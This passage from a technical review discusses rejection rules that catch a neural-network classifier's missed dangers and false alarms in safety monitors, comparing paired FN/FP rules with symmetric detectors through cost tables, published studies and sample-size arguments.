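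Lowering the network's threshold can achieve nearly the same result as retraining, without any new labels. In the 2018 tests, a threshold of 0.06 on the spiking neuron removed all 10 false negatives per 10,000 states and added about 47 false positives, or 4.7 for each false negative removed. Retraining in 2017 added 4.8. On the fuel-control model, a threshold of 0.34 removed 12 false negatives and added about 22 false positives, while retraining removed 18 and added 241. Removing the last few false negatives may add the most false positives for each one removed, but retraining on false negatives alone seems mainly to enlarge the region that the network labels dangerous.

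For a pair of rejection rules, this moves the shortage of errors from one rule to the other. After the 2017 retraining, an FP rule would have about eight times as many errors to learn from, while an FN rule might have none. If the network has trained on the false negatives that the search finds, they cannot make up the shortage, because the network will probably classify them correctly. A designer could instead hold some of them out of training for the FN rule. These would be useful for checking whether the rule catches confident mistakes, but they would be a poor basis for its threshold, since the search targets extreme cases.

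## Combining the two rules into one decision

The monitor must combine the four learned thresholds into one decision to accept or reject each prediction. In 2019, Bortolussi and colleagues did this with a formula they call a "conservative combination".

### The 2019 global rule

Let $a_{FN}$ and $a_{FP}$ be the two confidence thresholds and $b_{FN}$ and $b_{FP}$ the two credibility thresholds. The global rule rejects the prediction for $x$ if

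$$\text{conf}(x)<\max(a_{FN},a_{FP})\quad\text{or}\quad \text{cred}(x)<\max(b_{FN},b_{FP}).$$

A score is below the larger of two thresholds exactly when it is below at least one of them. The global rule therefore rejects every prediction that either the FN rule or the FP rule would reject.

The global rule applies the same thresholds whatever the predicted label. Suppose the FN thresholds are 99.70% for confidence and 0.05 for credibility, and the FP thresholds are 99.60% and 0.08. The global rule uses the higher of each, 99.70% and 0.08. If the network labels a state negative with a confidence of 99.98% and a credibility of 0.06, the FN rule accepts the prediction. The global rule rejects it because 0.06 is below the FP credibility threshold, even though a negative prediction cannot be a false positive.

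The global rule thus has the same form as a symmetric detector, with one confidence threshold and one credibility threshold for all predictions. With the 2019 scores, confidence and credibility both rise with the likelihood $L$ of the predicted label, so each of the four thresholds sets a minimum value of $L$, and only the highest minimum affects the decision. Apart from random tie-breaking, the global rule therefore rejects exactly the predictions that the stricter of the two rules would reject on its own.

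Combining the two rules limits what a designer can achieve with the penalty settings. Raising $r_{FN}$ to catch more missed dangers can also make the monitor reject more positive predictions, even though a positive prediction cannot be a missed danger. Lowering $r_{FP}$ to tolerate more false alarms reduces rejections only while the FP rule is the stricter one. Once the FN rule is stricter, lowering $r_{FP}$ further has no effect, and the monitor keeps rejecting alarms the designer was willing to accept.

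The shortage of errors is an argument for the global rule. With ten known false negatives, a threshold at the highest credibility among them accepts one future false negative in 11 on average. The global rule also uses the 15 false positives. If both types of error have similar credibility, a threshold at the highest of all 25 values accepts one future false negative in 26 on average. However, the global rule rejects more predictions, and a single detector trained on all 25 errors would have the same advantage.

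### Using the predicted label

Using the FN thresholds alone removes the influence of the FP rule, but the monitor still rejects positive predictions with low scores. To avoid that, it has to check the label first and apply the FN rule only to negative predictions. It can then accept every positive prediction or apply the FP rule to them:

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}R_{FN}(x) & \text{if the prediction is negative,}\\ R_{FP}(x) & \text{if the prediction is positive.}\end{cases}$$

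The worked example has 10,000 cases in five groups, with probabilities of danger from 0.001 to 0.95. The loss is 100 for a missed danger, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a rejection. With these losses, the FN rule rejects predictions with more than a 1% chance of error, and the FP rule rejects those with more than a 20% chance.

| Combination | Rejections | FN left | FP left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
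| No rejection | 0 | 64 | 100 | 6,900 |
| FN threshold for every prediction | 2,000 | 8 | 0 | 2,800 |
| FN rule for negative predictions only | 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 2,300 |
| Each rule for its own label | 1,200 | 8 | 40 | 2,200 |

The 2019 formula applies the stricter limit of 1% to all predictions, which gives the result in the second row. All three combinations leave the same eight false negatives and differ only in how they treat positive predictions. The global rule rejects all 1,000 of these, including 800 with a 95% probability of danger. Rejecting those 800 adds 800 to the total loss and prevents 40 false alarms, which would have added 200. The net increase of 600 is the whole difference between the global rule and the label-specific pair.

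The FP rule contributes little here. It rejects 200 cases at a cost of 200 and prevents 60 false alarms that would have cost 300, so it saves 100, while the FN rule saves 4,600. How the savings are split between the rules depends on the classifier's cut between negative and positive predictions. If a designer first moves the cut from 0.5 to 0.048, the best single cut for these costs, the 200 cases with a 20% probability of danger become positive predictions. The FN rule then saves 800 and the FP rule saves 700, but together they still reject the same 1,200 cases, and the total cost is still 2,200.

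Some monitors, such as the one *LFA* (2026) describes for object detectors in automated vehicles, deal only with missed dangers. In its training data, a camera frame counts as an error if at least one real object has no matching detection of the same class. False detections do not count. Earlier monitors learned to predict the detector's average precision on a frame, which can hide a single missed object. A designer cannot restrict the *LFA* rule to negative predictions, because each frame contains many predictions and any frame might have a missed object.

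In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues mention another design for catching false negatives, a drone monitor by Yel and others that analyses the network mathematically to find input regions where they might occur. This could reveal confident mistakes that an uncertainty score misses, but it works only for networks with sigmoid activation functions.

### What the fallback does with a rejected alarm

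The costs in the table assume a fallback that decides every rejected case correctly at a cost of 1. If the only fallback is the certified controller of a Simplex architecture, a rejection has the same effect as an alarm.

With this fallback, all three combinations in the table leave 8 false negatives and cause 1,044 false alarms, for a total cost of 6,020. A well-placed single cut would reduce the total to 3,700. The FN rule performs badly because its 1% limit was set for a check with a low cost, and it now turns 800 cases with a 2% probability of danger into alarms. The right limit for this fallback is about 4.8%, the same as the best single cut.

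A rejection rule based on $L$ then amounts to a lower classification threshold. If the monitor rejects every prediction with $L$ below 0.97, the certified controller takes over whenever the network's output for the positive class is above 0.03. Phan and colleagues could produce the same behaviour by setting their classification threshold to 0.03. The conformal scores and support vector classifiers would then serve only to choose that threshold.

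Including the FP rule, which is trained to catch false alarms, can even cause unnecessary switches. When the global rule rejects a negative prediction only because of the FP threshold, the certified controller takes over.

An FP rule is useful only if a further check can clear its alarms. Jäger and colleagues describe Simplex designs with such a check. The monitor predicts the system's state one step ahead, and if that state is outside the region from which the safe controller can recover, the monitor computes whether the system could still return to that region. Other designs verify whole sequences of commands while the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if verification takes too long. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes switching logic that computes the states a vehicle can reach, but only over a short time.

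The check must also finish before its answer is out of date. It examines one state and looks ahead by the time limit $T$, so an answer that takes longer than $T$ covers only a period that has already passed. The safe controller can avoid this problem by holding the system steady while the check runs, as in the water-tank example.

That is not always possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a predefined roll and pull. Clearing the alarm after this manoeuvre has begun would be too late to avoid the disruption, so the check would have to happen beforehand and leave enough time for the manoeuvre.

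Needless rejections also use up the checker's capacity. At 2.4 seconds per water-tank state, one exact checker can handle at most 4.2% of the predictions of a monitor that runs ten times a second. The initial global rule from 2019 rejected 5.97%, which is too many. After active learning it rejected 0.70%, which is well within the limit on average. But successive states in a running plant resemble each other, so rejections could still arrive in bursts and form a queue.

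### Two classifiers that reject when they disagree

The rules so far use the output of a single network and are trained on its few errors. A designer can instead train two classifiers on all the labelled cases, one with a heavy penalty for misses and the other with a heavy penalty for false alarms. The system gives their answer if they agree and rejects the case otherwise.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, proved that an ideal pair of this kind reproduces Chow's rule. If a false positive costs $\alpha$ and a false negative $1-\alpha$, the best classifier answers positive when the probability of the positive class, $p$, is above $\alpha$. For a rejection cost of $r$, Chow's thresholds are $r$ and $1-r$, so the designer trains one classifier with $\alpha=r$ and the other with $\alpha=1-r$. Each classifier only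 has to determine whether $p$ is above its threshold, not estimate $p$. With $r=0.2$, for example, the decision is positive whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

The same construction works for unequal costs. In the worked example the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.8, so the miss-weighted classifier weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the alarm-weighted classifier weights a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss. The second ratio differs from the actual costs, in which a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, because the alarm-weighted classifier only chooses between a positive answer and a rejection. A false alarm costs 4 more than rejecting a negative case, while rejecting a positive case costs 1 more than answering it correctly.

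Trained classifiers can also disagree in the opposite way, with the miss-weighted classifier answering negative and the alarm-weighted one answering positive. Ideal classifiers never do this, because $p$ would have to be both below the lower threshold and above the upper one. Charoenphakdee and colleagues reject these cases too. For more than two classes, they use the same approach with one classifier per class, and reject a case if no classifier answers positive or if more than one does.

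Tests of the method covered ten datasets, with rejection costs from 0.1 to 0.4. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped at random, one version of the method had the lowest cost in most tests. On the datasets with more than two classes, a standard network that rejected cases according to its estimated probabilities performed almost the same at every rejection cost. It remained overconfident even after recalibration and failed to reject ambiguous cases. All the tests counted every error equally, so the results support rejecting cases when classifiers disagree but do not cover rules that give priority to missed dangers.

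Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, prevent the contradictory answers instead of rejecting them. The contradiction arises where the boundaries of two independently trained classifiers cross. Straight boundaries with different slopes always cross somewhere, although this matters only if cases occur there. Their method trains a single classifier on two copies of the data:

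1. Duplicate every training example and add an extra input $z$, which is 0 in the first copy and a positive constant $h$ in the second.
2. In the first copy, give mistakes on positive cases the larger penalty. In the second, give it to mistakes on negative cases.
3. Train one ordinary classifier on both copies together.
4. Run the classifier twice on each new case, with $z=0$ and $z=h$, and reject the case if the two answers differ.

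A linear classifier trained this way computes $w\cdot x+vz+b$. Its two boundaries are

$$w\cdot x+b=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot x+b+vh=0.$$

The two boundaries have the same $w$, so they are parallel and cannot cross. The penalties determine how far apart they are. For curved boundaries, Sousa and Cardoso replace $w\cdot x$ with the output of a neural network and add $vz$ afterwards. Both versions use one score with two thresholds, much like Tortorella's method, except that training sets the score and the thresholds together.

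A full mistake crosses both boundaries, so it incurs both penalties. To match the worked example, negative cases need penalties of 1 in the first copy and 4 in the second, which add up to 5, the total penalty for a false alarm. Positive cases need 99 and 1, which add up to 100, the total for a miss. In each copy, the ratio of the negative penalty to the positive one is the same as in the corresponding separate classifier.

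The drawback is that both boundaries depend on the same score. If one set of measurements is best for detecting misses and another for detecting false alarms, two independent classifiers can weight them differently, but a shared score must use one weighting for both. In tests on artificial data and on ratings of cosmetic results after breast cancer treatment, the support vector version of the shared-score method performed better overall than the alternatives, including two independent classifiers. Sousa and Cardoso caution that they may have used one competing method incorrectly. Like Charoenphakdee and colleagues, they penalized both types of error equally.

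### Recovering missed people and removing false ones

Some image-recognition systems for driving handle the two errors one after the other. They use semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, building or human. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues count errors by whole regions. A false negative is a real human region that the prediction misses completely, and a false positive is a predicted human region that overlaps no real one.

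*MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) first applies a decision rule that recovers missed people. A standard network gives each pixel the most probable class, which favours common classes. The recovery rule instead divides each class's probability by how often that class occurs at the same position in the training images, then picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 10% probability of being human and 90% of being road, and at that position 2% of training pixels are human and 50% are road. Human scores 5 and road scores 1.8, so the rule labels the pixel as human.

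Using this rule is equivalent to making the penalty for missing a class inversely proportional to the class's frequency. Rottmann and colleagues present the rule as a way around the ethical problem of choosing explicit penalties. But the rule still implies a penalty for missing a person, and that penalty depends on how rare people are in the images, not on how much harm a miss would do.

The recovery rule produces many false detections of people, so Chan and colleagues add a filter. The filter checks only the human regions that the standard rule missed entirely. A second classifier, trained on regions known to be real or false, labels each one, and the system goes back to the standard prediction for those labeled false. The table gives the results for two networks on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

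| Network and method | False people | Missed people | Added false people per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, standard | 865 | 839 | – |
| MobileNetV2, recovery rule | 4,885 | 476 | 11.1 |
| MobileNetV2, recovery rule and filter | 1,606 | 553 | 2.6 |
| Xception65, standard | 774 | 679 | – |
| Xception65, recovery rule | 3,003 | 421 | 8.6 |
| Xception65, recovery rule and filter | 1,272 | 508 | 2.9 |

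The combination also did better than weakening the recovery rule. On MobileNetV2, a milder recovery rule without the filter left 1,988 false positives and 571 false negatives for people, both more than the combination left. However, the filter had the benefit of extra labelled data, since Chan and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the same 500 images.

On MobileNetV2, the filter removed 3,279 false detections of people but also lost 77 real people that the recovery rule had found, so it is worth using only if missing a person is less than about 43 times as bad as a false detection. For the more accurate Xception65, the limit is about 20. In a test on small photographs of single objects, the filter removed an average of 289 false positives but lost 144 correct recoveries, so the limit is about 2. A designer who gives very high priority to avoiding missed dangers might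 do better without the filter.

Because the filter acts last, it can create false negatives even though it is meant to remove false positives. The 2019 global rule avoids this because neither of its rules can cancel a rejection by the other. The segmentation system, however, always gives an answer, which is useful in a moving car where no slower check is available.

*Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) uses the same sequence for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. Additional training makes the network more sensitive to unknown objects but also produces many false positives, which a small classifier then removes.

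These filters can use information that the 2019 rejection rules lack. Rottmann and colleagues compared a filter that used several measures of each region with one that used only the network's average uncertainty. With Xception65, the first ranked a randomly chosen real region above a false one about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the second. In Chan and colleagues' system, the most useful clue was whether a supposed person was next to a bicycle, because a person beside one is likely to be a real rider.

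## Comparing the pair with a single symmetric detector

The obvious alternative to a pair of rules is a single detector that rejects the predictions most likely to be wrong, regardless of error type. Bortolussi and colleagues used a combined pair in 2019 and a single detector in 2021, which allows a tentative comparison. On the water tanks, both caught every error, but the pair rejected 5.97% of the states and the single detector 4.40%.

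These figures do not show that a single detector is better. Between the two papers, Bortolussi and colleagues changed their software, trained new networks, replaced the linear classifiers with one that has a curved boundary, and added a sixth system. Any of the first three changes could have affected the rejection rate on the tanks. The 2019 global rule itself has the form of a symmetric detector.

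### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same classifier and uncertainty score for the pair and the single detector, with both set to reject the same number of cases. Otherwise a better classifier, a more informative score or more rejections could explain the result. The test should also count accepted false negatives and accepted false positives separately.

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify three situations in which one rule is clearly better than another, provided that a rejection costs no more than an error:

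- Both rules reject the same number of cases, and one accepts more correct predictions.
- Both accept the same number of errors, and one rejects fewer cases.
- Both accept the same number of correct predictions, and one rejects more cases, so it accepts fewer errors.

These comparisons don't require an exact penalty for a rejection, but they assume the same penalty for every error. If a miss has a larger penalty than a false alarm, a rule can accept fewer errors and still have a higher total penalty. Condessa and colleagues consider a cost function designed for the task the ideal measure, where one exists.

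### The worked example at equal rejection rates

The worked example has such a cost function (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a rejection). The symmetric detector first rejects the predictions most likely to be wrong, so its order is the group at $p=0.7$ (a 30% chance of error), then 0.2 (20%), 0.95 (5%) and 0.02 (2%). The pair first rejects the predictions whose errors have the highest expected cost, so its order is 0.2, 0.02, 0.7 and 0.95.

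| Cases rejected | Symmetric detector: FN and FP left | Cost | Pair: FN and FP left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64 and 40 | 6,800 | 24 and 100 | 3,100 |
| 400 | 24 and 40 | 3,000 | 20 and 100 | 2,900 |
| 1,200 | 24 and 0 | 3,600 | 8 and 40 | 2,200 |
| 2,000 | 8 and 0 | 2,800 | 8 and 0 | 2,800 |

At 1,200 rejections, the symmetric detector makes half as many errors as the pair (24 against 48), but its errors cost 1,400 more. Both reject the 400 cases at $p=0.2$ and $p=0.7$. The symmetric detector uses its other 800 rejections on the positive predictions at $p=0.95$, preventing 40 false alarms that would have cost 200 in total. The pair instead rejects the negative predictions at $p=0.02$, preventing 16 misses that would have cost 1,600 in total.

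The gap depends heavily on the rejection rate. At 400 rejections it is only 100, and at 2,000 both rules reject the same cases. With each rule at its best rejection rate, the pair costs 2,200 and the symmetric detector 2,800. A comparison at a single rate can therefore mislead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the risk of an undetected failure over all thresholds instead. That suits researchers comparing methods in general, but a designer with a fixed number of reviewers needs the result at the rate those reviewers can handle, with the two types of error reported separately.

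The simplest alternative is to move the decision threshold to about 0.048 and reject nothing. This leaves 24 false negatives and 260 false positives, at a cost of 3,700. The symmetric detector also leaves 24 false negatives, but it rejects 1,200 cases and costs only 100 less. Reviewing those cases prevents the 260 false positives, which would have cost 1,300. A fair test should therefore also include a moved threshold.

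The pair's advantage at 1,200 rejections does not depend on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Sixteen misses outweigh 40 false alarms whenever a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad. Below that ratio, a correctly set pair would reject the same 1,200 cases as the symmetric detector. Between 2.5 and 300, it would reject the 1,200 cases that the pair rejects in the table. A rough estimate that a miss is "at least five times as bad, but not hundreds of times" is therefore enough to choose.

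### Graphs that hide the difference

Researchers often compare rejection rules with an accuracy-reject curve, which shows how accurate the accepted predictions are at each rejection rate. At 1,200 rejections, this curve would favour the symmetric detector, whose accepted predictions are 99.73% correct, compared with 99.45% for the pair. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) criticises such curves because they do not show the share of each class or which classes the classifier confuses.

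*Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) offers alternatives based on precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate). Among accepted cases, the pair has a recall of 99.0%. The symmetric detector has a recall of zero because it rejects all 1,000 positive predictions, so the only dangerous cases it accepts are the 24 misses.

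That makes the symmetric detector look worse than it is, because the reviewers receive nearly all the dangerous cases. A better measure divides the accepted misses by all 964 dangerous cases in the example, including the rejected ones. By this measure, the symmetric detector misses 2.5% of the dangerous cases and the pair misses 0.8%.

### Published comparisons

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, came close to a fair test. Their classifiers learn one typical example, or prototype, for each class and give a new case the label of the nearest prototype. For two of their three models, the certainty score is

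$$\frac{d^--d^+}{d^-+d^+},$$

where $d^+$ is the distance to the nearest prototype and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest one with a different label. The score is close to zero when the two prototypes are almost equally near. The third model uses its own estimate of the class probabilities. For each model, the researchers kept the classifier and score the same and compared one threshold for all cases with a separate threshold for each predicted class, over a wide range of rejection rates.

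On artificial data with two overlapping clusters, a single threshold and separate thresholds gave almost identical results. Separate thresholds greatly improved the two simpler models on a second artificial dataset, which had five clusters of very different widths and was designed to show where separate thresholds help. In a wide cluster, many correct predictions have a score that would be suspiciously low in a compact one, so no single threshold suits both. The most flexible model learns a different measure of distance for each class, which puts the scores on a similar scale, and it did as well with one threshold as with separate ones. On real data, separate thresholds also helped simple models most.

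One test used urine measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 102 benign and 45 malignant. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, separate thresholds made almost no difference until the rule rejected more than 10% of the patients, after which they gave higher accuracy. The curves plot only overall accuracy, so they can't be used to count how many malignant tumours the rules accepted as benign.

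Fischer and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch as many errors as possible, whatever the type. They therefore tested whether the same score can mean different things for different labels, but not the benefit of weighting misses more heavily. That weighting produces the whole difference in the worked example.

*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* also sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. Among thresholds at which the rejected predictions are correct no more than half the time, allowing for chance, it chooses those that give the highest accuracy on the accepted predictions. The paper compares this method with a single threshold that rejects any prediction whose likelihood is 0.5 or less. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both methods accepted 93.4% of the images. The accepted predictions were 92.3% correct with separate thresholds and 91.8% correct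 with the single threshold.

The arbitrary choice of 0.5 does not affect this comparison, because any single threshold that accepts 93.4% of the images must accept the same ones. More seriously, the researchers appear to have set the 100 thresholds on the same images they used to measure accuracy. Separate thresholds can fit the quirks of those images more closely than one threshold can, which might account for the half-point difference. With only two classes, the 0.5 rule gives no useful comparison, because the larger of the two likelihoods is never below 0.5. The rule rejected nothing on a set of film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable.

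In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 15 datasets, seven kinds of classifier and 3,150 runs. The positive class, such as fraud, disease or equipment failure, was always the rarer one. They used conformal prediction regions and rejected any case whose region did not contain exactly one label. One method had a single threshold, chosen so that about 90% of all regions would contain the true label. The other had a separate threshold for each class, aiming for 90% within each. The penalty was 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

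| Method | Positive cases whose true label was included | Rejection rate | Mean cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cut, no rejection | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Single threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Threshold for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |

The single threshold did worst on very unbalanced data. For failures in trucks' air-pressure systems, where negative cases outnumbered positive ones 58 to 1, with some classifiers it included the true label for fewer than 1% of positive cases.

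However, the class thresholds rejected three times as many cases, so the table does not show how the two methods would compare at the same rejection rate. The mean costs also seem to exclude the cost of reviewing rejected cases. Another variant rejected 71.9% of cases at a mean cost of 0.021, so if reviews were included, each would have to cost less than 0.03.

When reviews are also assigned a cost, class thresholds cost less than the single threshold as long as a review costs less than about 1.05, roughly the same as a false alarm. They cost less than the moved cut only if a review costs about 0.51 or less. The single threshold costs more than the moved cut even if reviews are free. On these datasets, then, a symmetric rule with this target was worse than a well-placed cut with no rejection rule.

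*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* instead compares rejection rates at similar error rates. Its method trains a separate rule for each class and aims to keep the error rate within each class at 5%. The competing method, from Lei (2014), estimates one probability for each case and sets two thresholds on it. Both methods treat the classes separately, so the comparison tests whether two rules trained for different purposes can do better than two thresholds on a shared score.

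The trained rules rejected fewer cases than the thresholds on all six datasets. In a simulated telescope dataset of 19,020 events, the trained rules rejected 43.3% of cases and the thresholds rejected 59.7%. Both methods had error rates between 4% and 5% in each class. On spinal measurements from 310 patients, the rejection rates were 25.9% and 35.1%, but each varied by 10 percentage points or more between runs. The trained rules were neural networks, while Lei's threshold method estimated probabilities in a different way, so a better model could explain much of the improvement.

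### When one detector is enough

A single detector is easier to train because it learns from false negatives and false positives together. Hendrickx and colleagues note that several thresholds need more data and computation than one. Singh and colleagues warn that a class threshold becomes unreliable when the calibration set has fewer than about 50 examples of that class. A single detector also doesn't require people to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two errors are about equally harmful, it rejects nearly the same cases as a pair would, so the pair's extra settings bring little benefit.

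Even when false positives and false negatives have very different costs, a designer with trustworthy probabilities can use a single detector that ranks predictions by expected cost, like the rule that Franc and colleagues derived. In the worked example, this detector and the pair reject the same three groups, those whose expected cost is above the cost of a rejection. The saving over the symmetric detector comes from including the costs, which a single rule can do as well as a pair.

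Separate rules have a stronger case when the score is wrong in different ways for each label. Suppose the classifier is overconfident about some negative predictions and reports $p=0.005$ for the 800 cases whose true probability of danger is 0.02. The expected-cost detector now puts their expected cost at 0.5 and accepts them. The result is 24 false negatives, 40 false positives and a total cost of 3,000. An FN rule trained on past errors would find a 2% miss rate among these predictions and reject them all, which brings the total cost back to 2,200.

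Recalibrating the probabilities would also solve this problem. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a designer can calibrate a score until one threshold works everywhere. For a binary classifier, a single calibration curve covers both labels, because negative predictions have low $p$ and positive ones have high $p$. The likelihood $L$ is the same for a negative prediction at $p=0.05$ and a positive one at $p=0.95$, so it does not distinguish between them.

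A generally better score does not correct differences between classes if it treats every class the same way. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested four such scores from the same image classifier in 48 configurations, each with one shared threshold. One was the plain likelihood, and the other three combined the classifier's outputs for altered copies of each image. All four did about equally badly for the worst-served class. Calibration helps only if it adjusts the scores where each label's errors occur.

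Separate thresholds can correct a score whose scale differs between labels, but not one that ranks a label's predictions in the wrong order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example from image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. When one class was made rare, strengthening the privacy protection made the scores steadily worse at ranking examples of that class, until the rule accepted wrong predictions before correct ones. The designer would then need a different score, because moving the threshold would not help.

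Before training a pair of detectors, a designer can check whether one would be enough by grouping held-out labelled cases by predicted label and score, then comparing the groups' error rates. If positive and negative predictions with the same score are wrong equally often, a single detector weighted by misclassification cost is enough. When errors are rare, though, each group will contain very few of them, so the comparison may miss a real difference.

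### How many errors a test needs

A rule that catches every false negative in a test may still miss some in use. If the rule accepts a share $m$ of the classifier's false negatives, it has a probability of $(1-m)^n$ of catching $n$ of them in a row. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

When a test finds no failures, this is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. Phan and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method for their networks' error rates. The last column of the table assumes the spiking neuron's original rate of 17.2 false negatives per 10,000 random states.

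| False negatives, all caught | Share the rule may still accept | Labelled states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16% | about 10,000 |
| 59 | 5% | about 34,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 174,000 |

A test of 10,000 states therefore cannot rule out that the monitor accepts one false negative in seven. If the monitor accepts even one false negative during the test, the number of false negatives needed rises from 59 to 93 for a limit of 5%, and from 299 to 473 for 1%. The water tanks have only 9.6 false negatives per 10,000 states, so finding 299 would take about 311,000 labels. The exact checker takes 2.4 seconds per label, so it would need more than eight days. Labelling only the rejected states would be much quicker, but it would reveal none of the errors the rule accepts.

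A better network makes the test harder because it leaves fewer errors to test on. After active learning, the five networks from 2019 together made 24.4 false negatives in 50,000 test states. Even if a rule had caught them all, it could still accept about 12% of false negatives in new states.

Rejection rates are much easier to measure than detection rates. With 10,000 random states, a measured rejection rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Two rules can therefore have clearly different rejection rates in a test that is far too small to separate their detection rates. When both rules catch nearly every error, the choice between them often depends on which rejects fewer cases.

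To show that one rule catches more false negatives than another, a test needs errors that one rule catches and the other misses. If the rules were equally good, each would be equally likely to catch such an error. The probability that the same rule catches all of them would be about 6% for five errors and 3% for six, so a significant result at the usual 5% level requires at least six. If one rule catches 99% of false negatives and the other 97%, a test needs about 300 false negatives to produce six such errors, even if the better rule catches all six.

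Comparing two rules takes fewer labels than measuring either one, because a case that both accept or both reject cannot affect the difference between them. A designer can run both rules on a large unlabelled sample and label only the cases on which they disagree. In the worked example, when each rejects 1,200 of the 10,000 cases, the pair and the symmetric detector disagree on 1,600. Labelling those would reveal all 16 of the extra misses that the symmetric detector accepts and all 40 of the extra false alarms that the pair accepts. It would not reveal the eight misses that both rules accept.

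## Guaranteeing a limit on each error rate

None of the rules described so far guarantees a limit on either type of error. The 2019 thresholds worked well on test states, but training on an unlucky draw of calibration data could produce thresholds that accept many more missed dangers. A plant's owner or a regulator may want a limit in advance, for example that the monitor misses at most 1% of the dangerous states it decides by itself. Before guaranteeing such a limit, the designer has to choose which cases to count in the denominator of the error rate.

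### Which cases to divide the errors by

A selective error rate counts only the cases that received an answer. It can be calculated separately for each true class:

$$R_{FN}=P(\text{answer negative}\mid\text{truly positive, answered}),$$
$$R_{FP}=P(\text{answer positive}\mid\text{truly negative, answered}).$$

Two other rates are easy to confuse with these. The pooled error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, whatever the true class. The error share within a predicted label is the share of answers with that label that are wrong, such as the share of alarms that are false. The table compares the rates in the worked example, where the symmetric detector and the pair each reject 1,200 of the 10,000 cases.

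| | Symmetric detector | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled error among answered cases | 24 of 8,800 (0.27%) | 48 of 8,800 (0.55%) |
| Errors among negative answers | 24 of 8,800 (0.27%) | 8 of 8,000 (0.10%) |
| Errors among positive answers | no positive answers | 40 of 800 (5.0%) |
| Misses among answered positives, $R_{FN}$ | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 768 (1.0%) |
| False alarms among answered negatives, $R_{FP}$ | 0 of 8,776 (0%) | 40 of 8,032 (0.5%) |
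| Misses among all positives | 24 of 964 (2.5%) | 8 of 964 (0.8%) |

A 0.5% limit on the pooled error would admit the symmetric detector and exclude the pair, even though the symmetric detector misses every dangerous case it answers. The error share among its negative answers does not reveal this either, because only 24 of those 8,800 answers are misses.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, by Bradley Rava and Bowen Gang, argues for selective error rates, which divide the errors in a class by the number of answered cases in that class. If the denominator includes rejected cases, a rule can have a low error rate simply because it rarely answers. A selective rate is also never lower than the matching rate over all cases of the class, so a limit on the selective rate applies to both.

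However, like recall among accepted cases, the selective rate can make a rule look worse than it is. If the pair also rejected its 800 positive predictions at $p=0.95$, its selective false negative rate would rise from 1% to 100%, even though it would still accept the same eight misses. A limit on misses as a share of all positives avoids this problem. The selective rate matters more when people will rely on the automatic answers.

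### When one cut cannot meet both limits

Neyman–Pearson classification limits one error rate and minimizes the other without rejecting any cases, but the second rate can still be too high. Suppose both limits in the worked example are 2%. To miss at most 2% of the 964 dangerous cases, the designer must put the cut below $p=0.02$. That leaves 8 misses but produces 1,044 false alarms, or 11.6% of the truly negative cases. A cut at 0.5 lowers the false alarm rate to 1.1% but misses 6.6% of the dangerous cases. No cut between the groups satisfies both limits.

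With rejection, the monitor can meet both limits. If it keeps the cut at 0.5 and rejects the 1,000 negative predictions at $p=0.02$ and $p=0.2$, its selective rates are 0.9% for misses and 1.2% for false alarms. It doesn't need an FP rule to meet these limits.

Overlap between the classes can prevent a single cut from meeting both limits. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 2 apart. With false positives limited to 10%, the best single cut misses 23.6% of the positives. A cut halfway between the averages has an error rate of 15.9% in both classes. If the averages are 3 apart, the halfway cut has an error rate of 6.7% in both classes, so it meets limits of 10% without rejection.

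In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) studied how few cases a classifier can reject while keeping its errors within a given limit. When both error rates are limited, the best rule has the same form as the cost rule, with two thresholds on the probability that a case is positive. The thresholds depend on the limits instead of the costs.

How many rejections this takes depends heavily on how good the classifier already is. For two classes of equal size that each follow a bell curve, lowering both error rates from 1% to 0.1% requires rejecting about 6% of cases, while lowering them from 10% to 1% requires rejecting about half. Ndaoud and colleagues proved that as the target error rate approaches zero, the share of cases that must be rejected also approaches zero if the classes are more than half as far apart as they would have to be to meet the target without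 rejection. If they are less than half as far apart, the share approaches 100%.

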